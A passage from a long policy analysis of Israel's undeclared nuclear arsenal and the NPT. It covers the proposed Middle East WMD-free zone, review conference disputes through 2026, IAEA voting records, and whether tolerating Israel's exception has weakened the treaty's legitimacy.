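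Iraq sought a bomb because Israel had one, even though Israel had not declared it, and Libya may have done the same. Nobody has found a government that was ready to build a bomb but held back because Israel had not declared its own. Israel's silence may well have helped Sadat ratify the NPT, but that is an inference from his circumstances. Confirming it would take records of his discussions with his advisers in 1980 and 1981, which Egypt has not released.

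## Why does a weapon-free zone in the Middle East divide the treaty's review conferences?

When Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, it could no longer offer its membership in exchange for Israel's. Egyptian diplomats have since relied mainly on a proposal for a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which they have pressed for at the NPT's review conferences. The members meet about every five years and adopt a final document by consensus, so any government can block it. The last three conferences to agree on anything substantial, in 1995, 2000 and 2010, all made concessions to the Arab states on the zone. In 2015 the Arab states and the United States could not agree on a further concession, and the conference failed.

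### What the zone would require

Iran, then still under the Shah, proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone at the UN General Assembly in 1974, with Egypt as co-sponsor. The Assembly approved it by 128 votes to none, with Israel and Burma abstaining. In 1980 Israel offered its own version, in which the region's states would negotiate the zone directly, as the Latin Americans had done for theirs. It then withdrew that text and let Egypt's resolution pass without a vote, and it continued to let Egypt's resolution pass this way every year for decades. Israel gave up little by doing so, because such resolutions are not binding.

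President Mubarak widened the proposal in April 1990 to cover chemical and biological weapons. This addressed Israel's objection that a purely nuclear zone would disarm Israel while letting its enemies keep their poison gas. It also gave Egypt a concession to offer, since Egypt has never signed the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Israel has signed that treaty but not ratified it.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints an outline of the zone that Arab states and Iran discussed at a UN conference in 2021. Members would promise not to research, make, test, stockpile or control nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or help anyone else do so. They would not let other countries station such weapons on their territory or move them across it. Some delegates wanted to extend the ban to territorial waters, which could affect visiting American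 warships. Inspections could rely on IAEA safeguards and the existing chemical weapons inspectorate, perhaps with a regional body as well.

The nuclear ban would add little to what most countries in the region already promised when they joined the NPT. Israel would have to reveal its weapons, dismantle them and open Dimona to inspectors. None of the world's five existing nuclear-weapon-free zones had to disarm a member. South Africa had scrapped its bombs before African governments signed their zone treaty in 1996. IAEA inspectors checked its records and sites after it dismantled the bombs, so inspectors can verify past disarmament if the government wants to prove it, as South Africa's did.

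Countries outside the region would have duties too. The five nuclear-weapon states would promise in a protocol never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Some of the governments involved think the region may also need to deal with nuclear-armed countries outside the NPT, which presumably means India and Pakistan.

### The bargain of 1995

In 1995 the NPT's members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The decision required only a majority, and by the last week of the conference more than a hundred governments had co-sponsored a Canadian motion for indefinite extension. The United States had enough votes to win but did not want to force a vote, because a treaty extended over the objections of a large minority would have looked fragile.

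Egypt and other Arab states objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel remained outside it. They proposed a resolution that criticised Israel by name, which the United States rejected. After hurried bargaining, the United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its official papers), sponsored a milder text. The conference adopted both their resolution and the extension on 11 May without a vote.

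The resolution called on all states in the Middle East that had not yet joined the NPT, "without exception", to do so as soon as possible and put their nuclear facilities under full safeguards. It also called for practical steps towards a zone, and asked NPT members, above all the five nuclear-weapon states, to make their "utmost efforts" to help. It did not name Israel, which was easier in 1995 than it would be now because Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Djibouti had not joined either. Since Oman joined in 1997, "without exception" has meant only Israel.

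Arab governments regard the resolution as part of the deal to extend the treaty. Tariq Rauf, who belonged to Canada's delegation in 1995 and later worked for the IAEA, likewise calls it an essential part of the package that persuaded the Arab members in *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026). The United States accepted a similar view in 2000, when the review conference agreed that the resolution was part of the basis on which members had extended the treaty "without a vote".

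The absence of a vote matters because the treaty would very probably have been extended indefinitely even if the Arab states had voted against it. In 1995 they traded their consent, which Washington valued highly, for the resolution, but they could not have stopped the extension. Arab diplomats tend to make a stronger claim for the resolution's role. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025), the governments at that meeting said that the resolution had provided the basis for the indefinite extension, and did not mention the missing vote.

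Thirty-one years later, Israel has not joined and there is no zone. On a fair reading of the resolution, the sponsors promised only to try and set no deadline, and nobody else can sign a treaty for Israel. But it is hard to describe American policy since then as "utmost efforts". Three years after his government sponsored the resolution, Bill Clinton reportedly signed the first of the presidential letters about Israel's deterrent.

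The Arab states cannot take back their support for extending the treaty, because the extension is permanent. They can still withhold consensus at review conferences, where the proposed zone comes up every time. Under the 2026 agenda, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, delegates were to review the treaty in light of the 1995 decisions and resolution. The UN Secretariat also prepared a 19-page background paper for them, *Implementation of the resolution on the Middle East* (2026).

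### Israel's name and a promised meeting

At the 2000 conference, the members noted that every state in the Middle East except Israel now belonged to the NPT. They reaffirmed "the importance of Israel's accession" and of safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, and agreed that the 1995 resolution would remain valid until its goals were met. The Americans reluctantly agreed to name Israel, but they also wanted the document to mention Iraq's failure to comply with inspectors. American and Iraqi diplomats argued over that until the conference had run past its closing time. Since then, Israel's supporters have often demanded that a document naming the state outside the treaty also name the members accused of cheating.

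Delegates to the 2005 conference spent much of the month arguing about the agenda and agreed on nothing of substance. By 2010 the United States had softened its position. Egypt, which was leading the Non-Aligned group of mostly developing countries, knew that President Obama wanted the conference to succeed after his Prague speech the year before.

The members agreed that the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution would convene a conference on the zone in 2012, "to be attended by all States of the Middle East". They also repeated the earlier wording about Israel's accession to the treaty. The United States joined the consensus but immediately criticised the document for singling Israel out. Israel called the document hypocritical because it did not mention Iran, and said it would take no part in implementing it.

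The members had promised that Israel would attend a meeting, though Israel had no seat at the conference and had agreed to nothing. When Obama met Netanyahu that July, the White House said that the proposed meeting would take place only if all countries felt confident that they could attend, which in practice let Israel decide whether it happened.

### The meeting that did not happen

Finland agreed to host the meeting, and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, spent a year trying to arrange it. On 23 November 2012 the State Department announced that the meeting could not take place, because of conditions in the Middle East and because the region's governments had not agreed on terms. Russia and Britain issued their own statements, and Russia wanted a new date by the following April. Iran had said earlier that month that it would attend. It may have risked little by saying so, since Israel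 had not agreed to come, but the promise allowed Arab governments to say that Israel was the only obstacle.

On 29 April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a meeting in Geneva to prepare for the next review conference, saying it could not wait for ever. Egypt stayed in the NPT and returned for the next preparatory meeting in 2014.

Between October 2013 and June 2014, Laajava brought Israeli and Arab officials together for five informal meetings in Switzerland. Israel attended all five, and Iran attended one. The Israeli and Arab sides could not agree on an agenda for the formal conference, because Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general, including conventional forces, while the Arab side wanted to discuss only weapons of mass destruction. Still, Israeli officials discussed a zone with governments that did not recognise their country, and did so without confirming that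 Israel had any nuclear weapons.

By 2015 Egypt no longer trusted the three sponsors to convene the conference. That year's draft final document assigned the task to the Secretary-General, who was to hold the conference by 1 March 2016 and start a continuing process to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States called this an arbitrary deadline and refused to join the consensus. Britain and Canada also objected, and Netanyahu publicly thanked all three governments. They wanted the region's governments, including Israel, to agree on terms before anyone set a date. Because the conference planned for 2012 had not been held, Egypt expected that such a condition would let Israel postpone it indefinitely.

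Egypt came away without any mandate from the NPT's members, so it might have done better to accept a weaker text. But a weaker text would have repeated the promise of 2010, which Egypt had already seen broken.

### 2022 and 2026

The zone did not cause either of the next two failures. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, which its troops had occupied. By then, the Arab states had secured a conference on the zone through the General Assembly, which probably made the subject less urgent for them at the NPT review conferences.

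The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May, after four weeks, and failed mainly over Iran. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, issued his first draft on 6 May, unusually early. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, notes that this draft had a separate section on the 1995 Middle East resolution. Arab states and Iran wanted it to say plainly that Israel must accept safeguards, and to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The United States opposed both, and the wording on the Middle East shrank over successive revisions.

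Rauf followed the changes closely but was angry about them, so his descriptions of the passages on Israel and the sponsors probably make the final text sound as weak as possible. Several other accounts cover the changes on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) quotes the first draft's sentence on the attacks, which Viet later cut. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last.

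| Subject | Early drafts | Final draft, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's membership | All states in the region outside the NPT should join without further delay | Hardly any reference, according to Rauf |
| The three sponsors of the 1995 resolution | Their responsibilities for carrying it out | A vague aspiration, according to Rauf |
| Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites | "Grave concerns" about them, in the first draft only | General wording about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities |
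| Iran's nuclear programme | Findings that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and undeclared material | A paragraph in brackets, including the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" |

Observers also disagree about one verb in the final draft. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says that the document reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf, who compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph, says that it only "recalled" them. A government that reaffirms a promise accepts that it still holds, whereas recalling it only acknowledges that it was made. The Arab case rests on a promise from 1995, so Egypt would care which verb Viet used.

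The line about Iran first appeared in the 21 May draft. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, thought it much tougher than the previous draft, which had supported a diplomatic solution, but milder than some Western and Gulf delegations wanted. Iran was firing missiles at the Gulf during the same war, which helps explain why some Gulf governments wanted the conference to be harder on Iran even though the Arab Group, to which they belong, supported Iran's complaint about the bombing.

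Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report, citing diplomats in the room, that the United States insisted on keeping the line and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that Viet had removed the sentence about the attacks. Viet could have put the draft forward and made the United States or Iran block it in public. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, describes how he decided instead to announce that there was no agreement.

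The American representative said afterwards that his government had been ready to accept the final draft, so by then it evidently had no serious objection to the wording on the zone. The Arab Group complained in its closing statement that the draft met none of its main demands on the 1995 resolution, but it did not have to decide whether to block the draft because nobody put it forward. The next review conference is in 2031.

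### The conference at the United Nations

After 2015 the Arab states went to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a decision. On 22 December 2018 it adopted decision 73/546 by 88 votes to 4, with 75 abstentions. Israel, the United States, Liberia and Micronesia voted against. Britain, which had co-sponsored the 1995 resolution, abstained along with most of Europe.

The decision required the Secretary-General to hold a one-week conference in New York every year until the region's states finished a binding treaty on the zone. Every state in the Middle East, the five nuclear-weapon states and the relevant inspectorates were invited. The region's states would take all decisions by consensus, with the 1995 resolution as their terms of reference. The Secretary-General no longer had to wait for Israel to agree to a meeting, the point the Americans had refused to concede in 2015.

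Iran and the 22 members of the Arab League attended the first session in November 2019. Russia, China, Britain and France came as observers. Israel has never attended, and the United States is the only invited observer to have missed every session.

The states that attend have agreed on how to work, but on little of what a treaty would contain. In 2019 they adopted a declaration that committed them to negotiate a treaty and invited every other state in the region to join. They have since agreed on rules of procedure and set up a committee that meets between sessions to hear experts and discuss the subject topic by topic. The 2021 outline came from this work, but it records preliminary views and does not bind any government.

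They met for the sixth time in November 2025, under Morocco's chairmanship, with 22 states from the region present. They agreed that the nuclear-weapon states should promise unconditionally not to attack the zone with nuclear weapons, and that members should consult one another about suspected violations before taking a dispute to court. Some wanted the treaty to provide for fact-finding missions, while others thought these needed further study. Some also called the IAEA's Additional Protocol critical to a credible zone, but many insisted that joining it must remain voluntary.

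That session's report called Israel's absence a key challenge and asked future presidents of the conference to keep working through the Secretary-General to bring in Israel and the United States. It also condemned Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon, its attack on Iran, and the nuclear threats Israeli officials made in 2023. Many governments share those views, but the report would give Israeli diplomats little reason to attend.

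Oman presided over preparations for the seventh session. In September 2026 the committee was discussing which institutions would monitor a treaty and how the treaty would fit with existing agreements, according to Muscat Daily's *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons* (2026). Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026) reported that the session opened in New York on 16 November with Oman in the chair. The United Arab Emirates said there that it would work with all the region's states on a treaty and hoped for progress that took account of their legitimate security concerns, according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad. The Emirates recognised Israel in 2020, and this wording is much closer to Israel's than that of the 2025 report.

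Israel stays away from the zone conference even though the consensus rule would let it veto any decision there. It never accepted the 1995 resolution, which calls on it to join the NPT, and attending would appear to accept it. Israel would also face more than twenty governments that agree about its arsenal, and it would have to explain each veto. It loses little by staying away, because the others cannot disarm it through a treaty it hasn't signed. A treaty among themselves would add rules on chemical and biological weapons and some regional machinery, but almost all its nuclear promises would repeat ones they have already made.

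Some of the treaty's supporters worry that the UN conference relieves the sponsors of the 1995 resolution of responsibility for it. If the zone has its own forum, the United States can say that the NPT's review conferences need not discuss it. The states at the sixth session therefore recorded that the UN conference does not replace the resolution, and Rauf argues that the NPT's members remain responsible for it. Egypt wants to pursue the zone in both forums.

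### Who should move first

Israel says it supports a zone in principle, but its governments have long maintained that the region's states must first make peace, recognise one another and build confidence through smaller steps, such as notifying one another of military exercises. After some time at peace, the states could negotiate a zone directly, and disarmament would come last.

The strongest part of Israel's case is the compliance record of the NPT's members. The IAEA's board has found six countries in breach of their safeguards obligations, and four of them are in the region: Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s and did not know about Syria's reactor until after Israel had bombed it. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. If Israel dismantled its arsenal in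 return for similar promises and a neighbour cheated, Israel might not find out in time to rebuild.

Egypt and the Arab Group want Israel to join the NPT and accept safeguards first, or at least during peace talks. Speaking for the Arab Group in 2024, Iraq's delegate called on all NPT members to put more pressure on Israel to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to a United Nations record. Iran also demands that Israel join. Press TV's *Iran* (2026) reported that Iranian diplomats had warned that Israel's weapons and its refusal to sign threaten the whole non-proliferation regime. At the 2021 UN conference, one participant argued that the zone treaty should not be linked to the peace process.

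Egypt's best reply to Israel's demand that peace come first is that Egypt made peace in 1979 and Israel offered no limit on its arsenal in return. Nor did Israel offer one when Jordan made peace in 1994, or when the Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco established relations with it in 2020. Israel has also never said how much peace would be enough, so the condition looks to Egypt like a polite refusal. And if disarmament must wait until every government in the region recognises Israel, the most hostile of them, at present Iran, can block it indefinitely.

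Both arguments are good, but neither fully answers the other. Peace with some neighbours has not changed Israel's position, as Egypt points out, but Israel does not keep the bomb because of Egypt alone. Israel is right that signed commitments have failed in the Middle East, though this supports better inspection as much as it supports waiting. The 1995 resolution does not settle the matter, because it endorses the peace process as a contribution to a zone and calls on every state to join the NPT as soon as possible, without stating that either depends on the other.

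Latin America's experience partly supports both Egypt's and Israel's arguments. Governments there signed a zone treaty in 1967, when Argentina and Brazil were rivals with nuclear ambitions. Brazil joined under a provision that left it unbound until certain conditions were met, and Argentina signed but did not ratify. Both continued unsafeguarded nuclear work through the 1980s. They began to inspect each other's sites in 1991, after their relations had improved, and the treaty took full effect for them in 1994. Diplomats can therefore write the rules long before the countries concerned trust one another, as Egypt wants, but the rules may not restrain those countries until they do, as Israel would expect. The comparison with the Middle East is limited, because neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb to give up or denied the other's right to exist.

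The Middle East's one precedent of its own is the talks on arms control and regional security that Israel and several Arab states held after the Madrid peace conference of 1991. Iran, Iraq and Libya had no part in them, and Syria stayed away. The participants made some progress on exchanging military information and avoiding incidents at sea. Egypt then insisted on discussing nuclear weapons, Israel refused to do so at that stage, and the talks had broken down by the end of 1995. Israelis remember useful cooperation that Egypt spoiled, while Egyptians remember being able to discuss everything except nuclear weapons, which they had come to discuss.

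### What it would take to begin

Starting talks would require much less of Israel than finishing them. It would have to attend a meeting with nuclear weapons on the agenda and a zone without them as the agreed goal, while some of its neighbours still refused to recognise it. It could probably do this without giving up opacity, since its officials discussed the subject in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014 and can talk about the obligations of "all states in the region" indefinitely. Israel would find it harder to accept the goal, because it could expect Arab diplomats to ask for a timetable at the next meeting.

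A full negotiation would make opacity much harder to maintain. Inspectors cannot verify the dismantling of weapons that their owner will not confirm exist, and other governments would want a declaration long before that stage. The Non-Aligned members of the NPT already treat the arsenal as acknowledged. In a working paper for the 2026 conference, they describe Ehud Olmert's 2006 slip as a public admission. Unlike Washington, they never accepted his retraction.

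Egypt and the Arab Group would have to begin talks before Israel signs the NPT or sets a date for signing. They would need to let Israel raise missiles, conventional forces and the record of treaty members that cheated, and to accept tougher inspections than many of them now want. A government that insists on keeping the Additional Protocol voluntary can't expect Israel to disarm in reliance on ordinary safeguards, which failed in Iraq. Egypt fears that talks on these terms would fail as the talks after Madrid did, so it would probably want the plan to include nuclear disarmament from the beginning, even as the last step.

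Agreeing on a forum would also be a problem, because Israel will not accept terms of reference based on the 1995 resolution and the Arab states will not give up that resolution, the only promise they have in writing. Laajava's meetings avoided this dispute because they were informal and the governments did not have to agree on their purpose. The United States could help by attending the UN conference as an observer, which would not commit it to anything, since only the region's states make decisions there.

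Iran would have to negotiate with Israel, which it does not recognise and which has attacked it twice since June 2025. It would also have to let inspectors back into the sites that were bombed. Israel would hardly agree to a zone that did not include Iran. Iranian officials have attended the UN conference since 2019, but never with an Israeli delegation in the room.

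## Has the exception weakened the treaty's legitimacy?

Arab diplomats say that Israel's absence damages the NPT's credibility. Political scientists would more often use the term legitimacy, which Ian Hurd defined in 1999 as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule. Governments also obey rules because they fear punishment or because the rules suit them, so a treaty's members can keep complying long after they stop thinking it fair.

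The tolerance of Israel's arsenal has harmed the treaty in this way only if members resent it, act differently as a result, and put the treaty at risk by doing so. Critics of the exception have plenty of evidence that members resent it, less evidence that this resentment changes what governments do, and very little evidence that it has endangered the treaty.

### Counting the resentful

Governments complain about Israel every September at the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its members. The IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2024) gives typical examples. Uganda, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, said that a selective approach to nuclear weapons in the Middle East undermined the safeguards system. Lebanon objected to Israel having different legal rights and duties from its neighbours. Indonesia said that letting a country develop nuclear weapons outside the NPT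 amounted to betraying the commitment to disarmament.

The Arab Group said in its draft opening statement for the 2026 review conference that the treaty's credibility depended partly on bringing in every country and carrying out the 1995 resolution on the Middle East. It also complained that the IAEA applies different safeguards to countries that joined the treaty and those that did not.

Votes are slightly better evidence than speeches, which states can make without consequence. The IAEA's General Conference passed resolutions on "Israeli nuclear capabilities and threat" in 1988, 1989 and 1990, according to the agency's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). In 1991 it turned to a more general resolution on safeguards in the Middle East, which it passed by consensus for many years.

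In the 2000s the Arab states revived their campaign for a resolution naming Israel, and in 2009 they narrowly won. The IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009) shows that Canada's motion to adjourn the debate failed by 53 votes to 45, and that Sweden's request for a pause so that European Union members could consult failed on a tie. The conference then voted by 49 to 45, with 16 abstentions, for a resolution that expressed concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities and called on it to join the NPT. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has also never joined the NPT, voted in favour. Apart from Israel itself, every opponent was a European country or a close partner of the United States.

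The Arab states have not won a vote on the resolution since. They lost in 2010, after Washington warned that the resolution could derail wider efforts to ban nuclear weapons from the region, VOA reported. They withheld it in 2011 and 2012 in the hope that Israel would attend the planned meeting on the zone, and reintroduced it when the meeting did not happen, according to the Arms Control Association's *Resolution Calling Out Israel Fails* (2015). IAEA members rejected it in 2013 (Davenport, *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution*) and again in 2014 (The Times of Israel, *IAEA rejects Arab-backed resolution pressuring Israel to join NPT*).

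| Year | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | Rejected |

Before the 2015 vote, Netanyahu telephoned about thirty foreign leaders. The Arab states then stopped trying to win a vote but kept the subject on the agenda. In July 2025, Israel's ambassador complained that they had listed it for nine years without submitting a draft resolution, according to the IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of Israel* (2025). The IAEA's list of resolutions from that September's conference includes none with the agenda item's title.

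Israel describes these results as rejection by a growing majority. Opposition to the resolution did grow, but the Arab states lost only six votes between 2009 and 2015. Over the same period, the number of governments taking part rose from 110 to 137, and abstentions doubled to 33. The resentful group seems to have stayed at around 45 governments, while others that had not taken part before joined the vote to oppose the resolution or abstain.

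Far more governments support Egypt's general resolution, which calls for safeguards on every nuclear facility in the Middle East. In 2024 they passed it by 112 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Israel and the United States. Israel cast the only vote against one paragraph that year, as it had in 2023, when the IAEA recorded a vote of 114 to 1. The general resolution got 120 votes in 2025, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025). It passed again in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

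Most governments want Israel under safeguards, but fewer than a third of the IAEA's members were willing to criticise it by name. Some of those critics may care more about the Palestinians than about the treaty. In 2024, for example, the Arab Group opened its remarks on Israel's nuclear capabilities with a long passage about the war in Gaza.

### What Egypt will not sign

Egypt has refused three arms control agreements, citing Israel's position outside the NPT. Its diplomats feel that ratifying the NPT in 1981 without getting anything from Israel was a mistake, and they don't want to repeat it.

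Egypt has not accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that about 140 countries have brought into force. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including Egypt, have done so. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) counts nine countries still preventing this, among them China, Russia and the United States. Egypt has also never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993.

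Egypt's refusal to ratify the test ban is the best evidence that its stated reasons are sincere. Governments often give respectable reasons for doing what they wanted to do anyway, but Egypt has less to gain from this refusal than from its others. It has no bomb to test, and by ratifying it would give up only a bargaining chip.

Israel's position is a more doubtful explanation for Egypt's refusal to join the chemical weapons treaty. Most historians think that Egypt used poison gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, and as a member it would have to declare any remaining stocks and let inspectors in. Egypt may also have its own reasons to dislike closer nuclear inspections, since the IAEA criticised it in 2005 for experiments it had not reported. Israel's position could still be the main reason for all three refusals, even if it is also a convenient reason for these two.

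Other Arab governments have the same grievance, but most have acted differently. When the chemical weapons treaty opened for signature, the Arab League wanted its members to stay out until Israel joined the NPT. Several signed the chemical weapons treaty within the year, and Egypt is now the only League member that has not joined it. By September 2025, ten of the League's 22 members, including Jordan, Iraq, Libya and the United Arab Emirates, had Additional Protocols in force with the IAEA.

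The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a government that objects to the exception but still cooperates. In a speech at the United Nations, the UAE mission cited the country's Additional Protocol as a sign of its commitment to transparency. It also asked all governments to support the Arab resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, which in past years has called on Israel to join the NPT. The UAE wanted foreign help to build nuclear power stations, and accepting strict inspections made that help much easier to get. Libya accepted the Protocol after giving up its weapons programme, and Iraq did so after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

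Even Egypt has cooperated when it mattered most to Washington. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted by 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Israel's exception made Egypt's support harder to win, but Egypt voted in favour after the sponsors added one sentence linking the Iranian case to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. American diplomats had resisted the sentence because it alluded to Israel.

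Egypt's refusal to adopt the Additional Protocol still does some damage. Its safeguards agreement, in force since 1982, lets inspectors check the nuclear material it declares, but without the Protocol they have fewer ways to look for anything undeclared. This will matter more as Egypt builds its first nuclear power station at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast, with four Russian reactors. The refusal also gives other governments an example to cite. The Arab Group insisted in 2026 that joining the Protocol was a voluntary, sovereign decision. The United States undermined its case for the Protocol when it stopped demanding that Saudi Arabia adopt one.

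### A grievance or a pretext?

Israel responds that its critics are insincere. Just before the 2009 vote, its delegate said that several of the resolution's sponsors had themselves broken nuclear commitments and were creating a "diplomatic smokescreen" to hide their violations.

He had good evidence. In the same debate, Syria spoke about the danger of Israel's uninspected facilities, two years after Israel had bombed a reactor that Syria never declared. Iran's delegate, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, proposed that the IAEA send a mission to find out whether Israel had nuclear weapons, and offered to pay for it because the agency's budget was tight. Three days later, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had been working on it in secret for years.

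Iran's conduct over the Additional Protocol also suggests that the double standard has little effect on its decisions. Iran signed a protocol in 2003, began applying it in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. Israel was outside the NPT throughout, while Iran's relations with Washington changed.

Iran still uses the argument whenever it is under pressure. On 26 September 2026, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that disarmament efforts were futile if they ignored Israel's arsenal, according to Press TV's *Disarmament without dealing with Israel’s nukes is meaningless* (2026). The IAEA's board had reported Iran to the Security Council less than three weeks earlier.

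But the charge that critics use Israel as a pretext to distract from their own nuclear activities fits only some of them. Indonesia, for example, has no secret reactor. South Africa voted for the 2009 resolution and called on Israel in 2024 to join the NPT. It has a better claim than most governments to be taken seriously because it built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

A pretext can do harm by persuading people who take it seriously. Kattan's *Israel’s Nukes Derail U.S. Nonproliferation Goals* quotes Silvan Shalom, a former Israeli foreign minister, complaining that Israel's enemies always ask why it may have a bomb and Iran may not. They ask because they expect other governments to find the question reasonable. If enough governments did, Iran could break the rules at less risk.

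So far Israel's exception hasn't helped Iran much. The IAEA's board reported Iran by a large majority, even though Israel and the United States had been bombing it. Many governments that dislike the exception are evidently more opposed to an Iranian bomb.

### Security and fairness

Another reply to critics of the exception is that governments decide whether to seek a bomb based on their enemies, and that fairness hardly matters. This is mostly right about the decision to build one. Kattan writes that Iraqi, Libyan, Syrian and Iranian efforts "can only be understood" as reactions to the West's refusal to press Israel. That is much too strong, given Iran's war with Iraq and Saddam's wish to lead the Arab world. It also confuses Israel's bomb with the West's tolerance of it. Saddam wanted a bomb because Israel had one, and he would have been no less worried if the treaty had allowed Israel's.

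Miller and Scheinman are more careful. They trace Iran's interest in nuclear weapons to the Shah and the country's regional ambitions, and suggest that a friendlier government in Tehran might find Israel's arsenal less menacing. But they report that people across Iranian politics opposed giving up the nuclear option without some concession from Israel. That was more than twenty years ago, and since June 2025 Iranians have had far more direct reasons to want a bomb.

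The security reply is much less convincing about smaller decisions. Nobody's survival depends on whether Egypt ratifies the test ban or how Indonesia votes in Vienna, so governments can act on a grievance at little risk. Yet the treaty's members need many of these small acts of cooperation to catch cheats. If unfairness weakens the NPT, it probably does so by making it harder to tighten inspections or agree on penalties, rather than by leading anyone to build a bomb.

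### What research there is

Political scientists have studied this question mainly in relation to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In *International Security* in 2012, Jeffrey Knopf examined what he called the linkage argument, the idea that disarmament by the nuclear-armed states encourages others to support non-proliferation. He wrote that disarmament could, for example, make the treaty's bargain look fairer or help officials who favour cooperation win arguments at home. It could also backfire, because American allies might want their own bombs if they came to doubt American protection. He thought there was probably a link, but a limited one.

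In a statistical analysis published in 2016, Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist who defends American silence about Israel, found no connection between changes in the size of the American arsenal and other countries' behaviour, including whether they sought nuclear weapons or exported sensitive nuclear technology and how they voted on proliferation in the Security Council. His result counts against the simplest version of the linkage argument, but the number of American warheads is a crude measure of hypocrisy. A government that resents the United States for keeping nuclear weapons at all may not care how many it has.

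Neither study deals with the tolerance of Israel, whose effect would be even harder to test with Kroenig's method. Israel has never belonged to the NPT, so there are no years without the exception to use as a comparison. Researchers could run a survey experiment that reminds only some participants of Israel's arsenal, then asks all of them whether Iran should accept inspections. That would measure the effect on public opinion but would not reveal much about foreign ministries, whose officials already know about Israel's bomb and have to face the consequences of their answers.

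The nearest evidence about whether a belief in fairness changes behaviour comes from ordinary law. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, and this mattered more than whether they expected to be caught. But governments, unlike most Chicagoans, have to worry that a neighbour who breaks the rules could destroy their cities, so fear and self-interest probably influence them more than they did Tyler's respondents.

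### Members, withdrawals and failed conferences

The NPT's membership record suggests that resentment is not destroying the treaty. In more than fifty years, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and it blamed American hostility. Membership has grown from 43 countries, when the treaty came into force in March 1970, to about 190. Most of them joined after the *New York Times* reported Israel's bomb in July 1970, which is evidence against the idea that news of one bomb makes distant governments lose faith in the rule. The treaty also survived the absence of France and China, which did not join until 1992.

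But membership overstates the treaty's legitimacy. Most members never wanted a bomb, and a government that left would alarm its neighbours and lose access to nuclear technology, so many would stay even if they thought the treaty thoroughly unfair. Iran may become the second country to leave, and it would certainly cite Israel's exemption, but Iranian lawmakers began pressing for withdrawal in earnest only after the bombing and the IAEA's censure.

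Failed review conferences are a more sensitive measure, because any government can block agreement without giving up anything. Six of the eleven conferences so far (1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026) ended without agreement on substance. In 1995 the members extended the treaty but could not agree on a review of it. Disputes about disarmament, especially a test ban, were the main cause of failure in 1980 and 1990. Russia blocked agreement in 2022, and wording about Iran was the main obstacle in 2026. Only the 2015 failure was mainly about the zone, though Egypt's demands about the Middle East contributed to the failure in 2005, along with American and Iranian objections to the agenda.

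That count leaves out the dispute over the attacks on Iran at the 2026 conference. But removing the Israeli exception might not have saved that conference. Chatham House points out that it might well have failed for other reasons, since Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea and members were still arguing about Ukraine.

A failed conference also does limited harm, because every member's obligations remain in force and inspectors keep working. Chatham House still calls the treaty's record at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "impressive" by historical standards. But members cannot agree on new rules when they need them. After three failures in a row, they will have gone at least 21 years, from 2010 to 2031, without agreeing on how to strengthen the treaty.

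### The promise of the five

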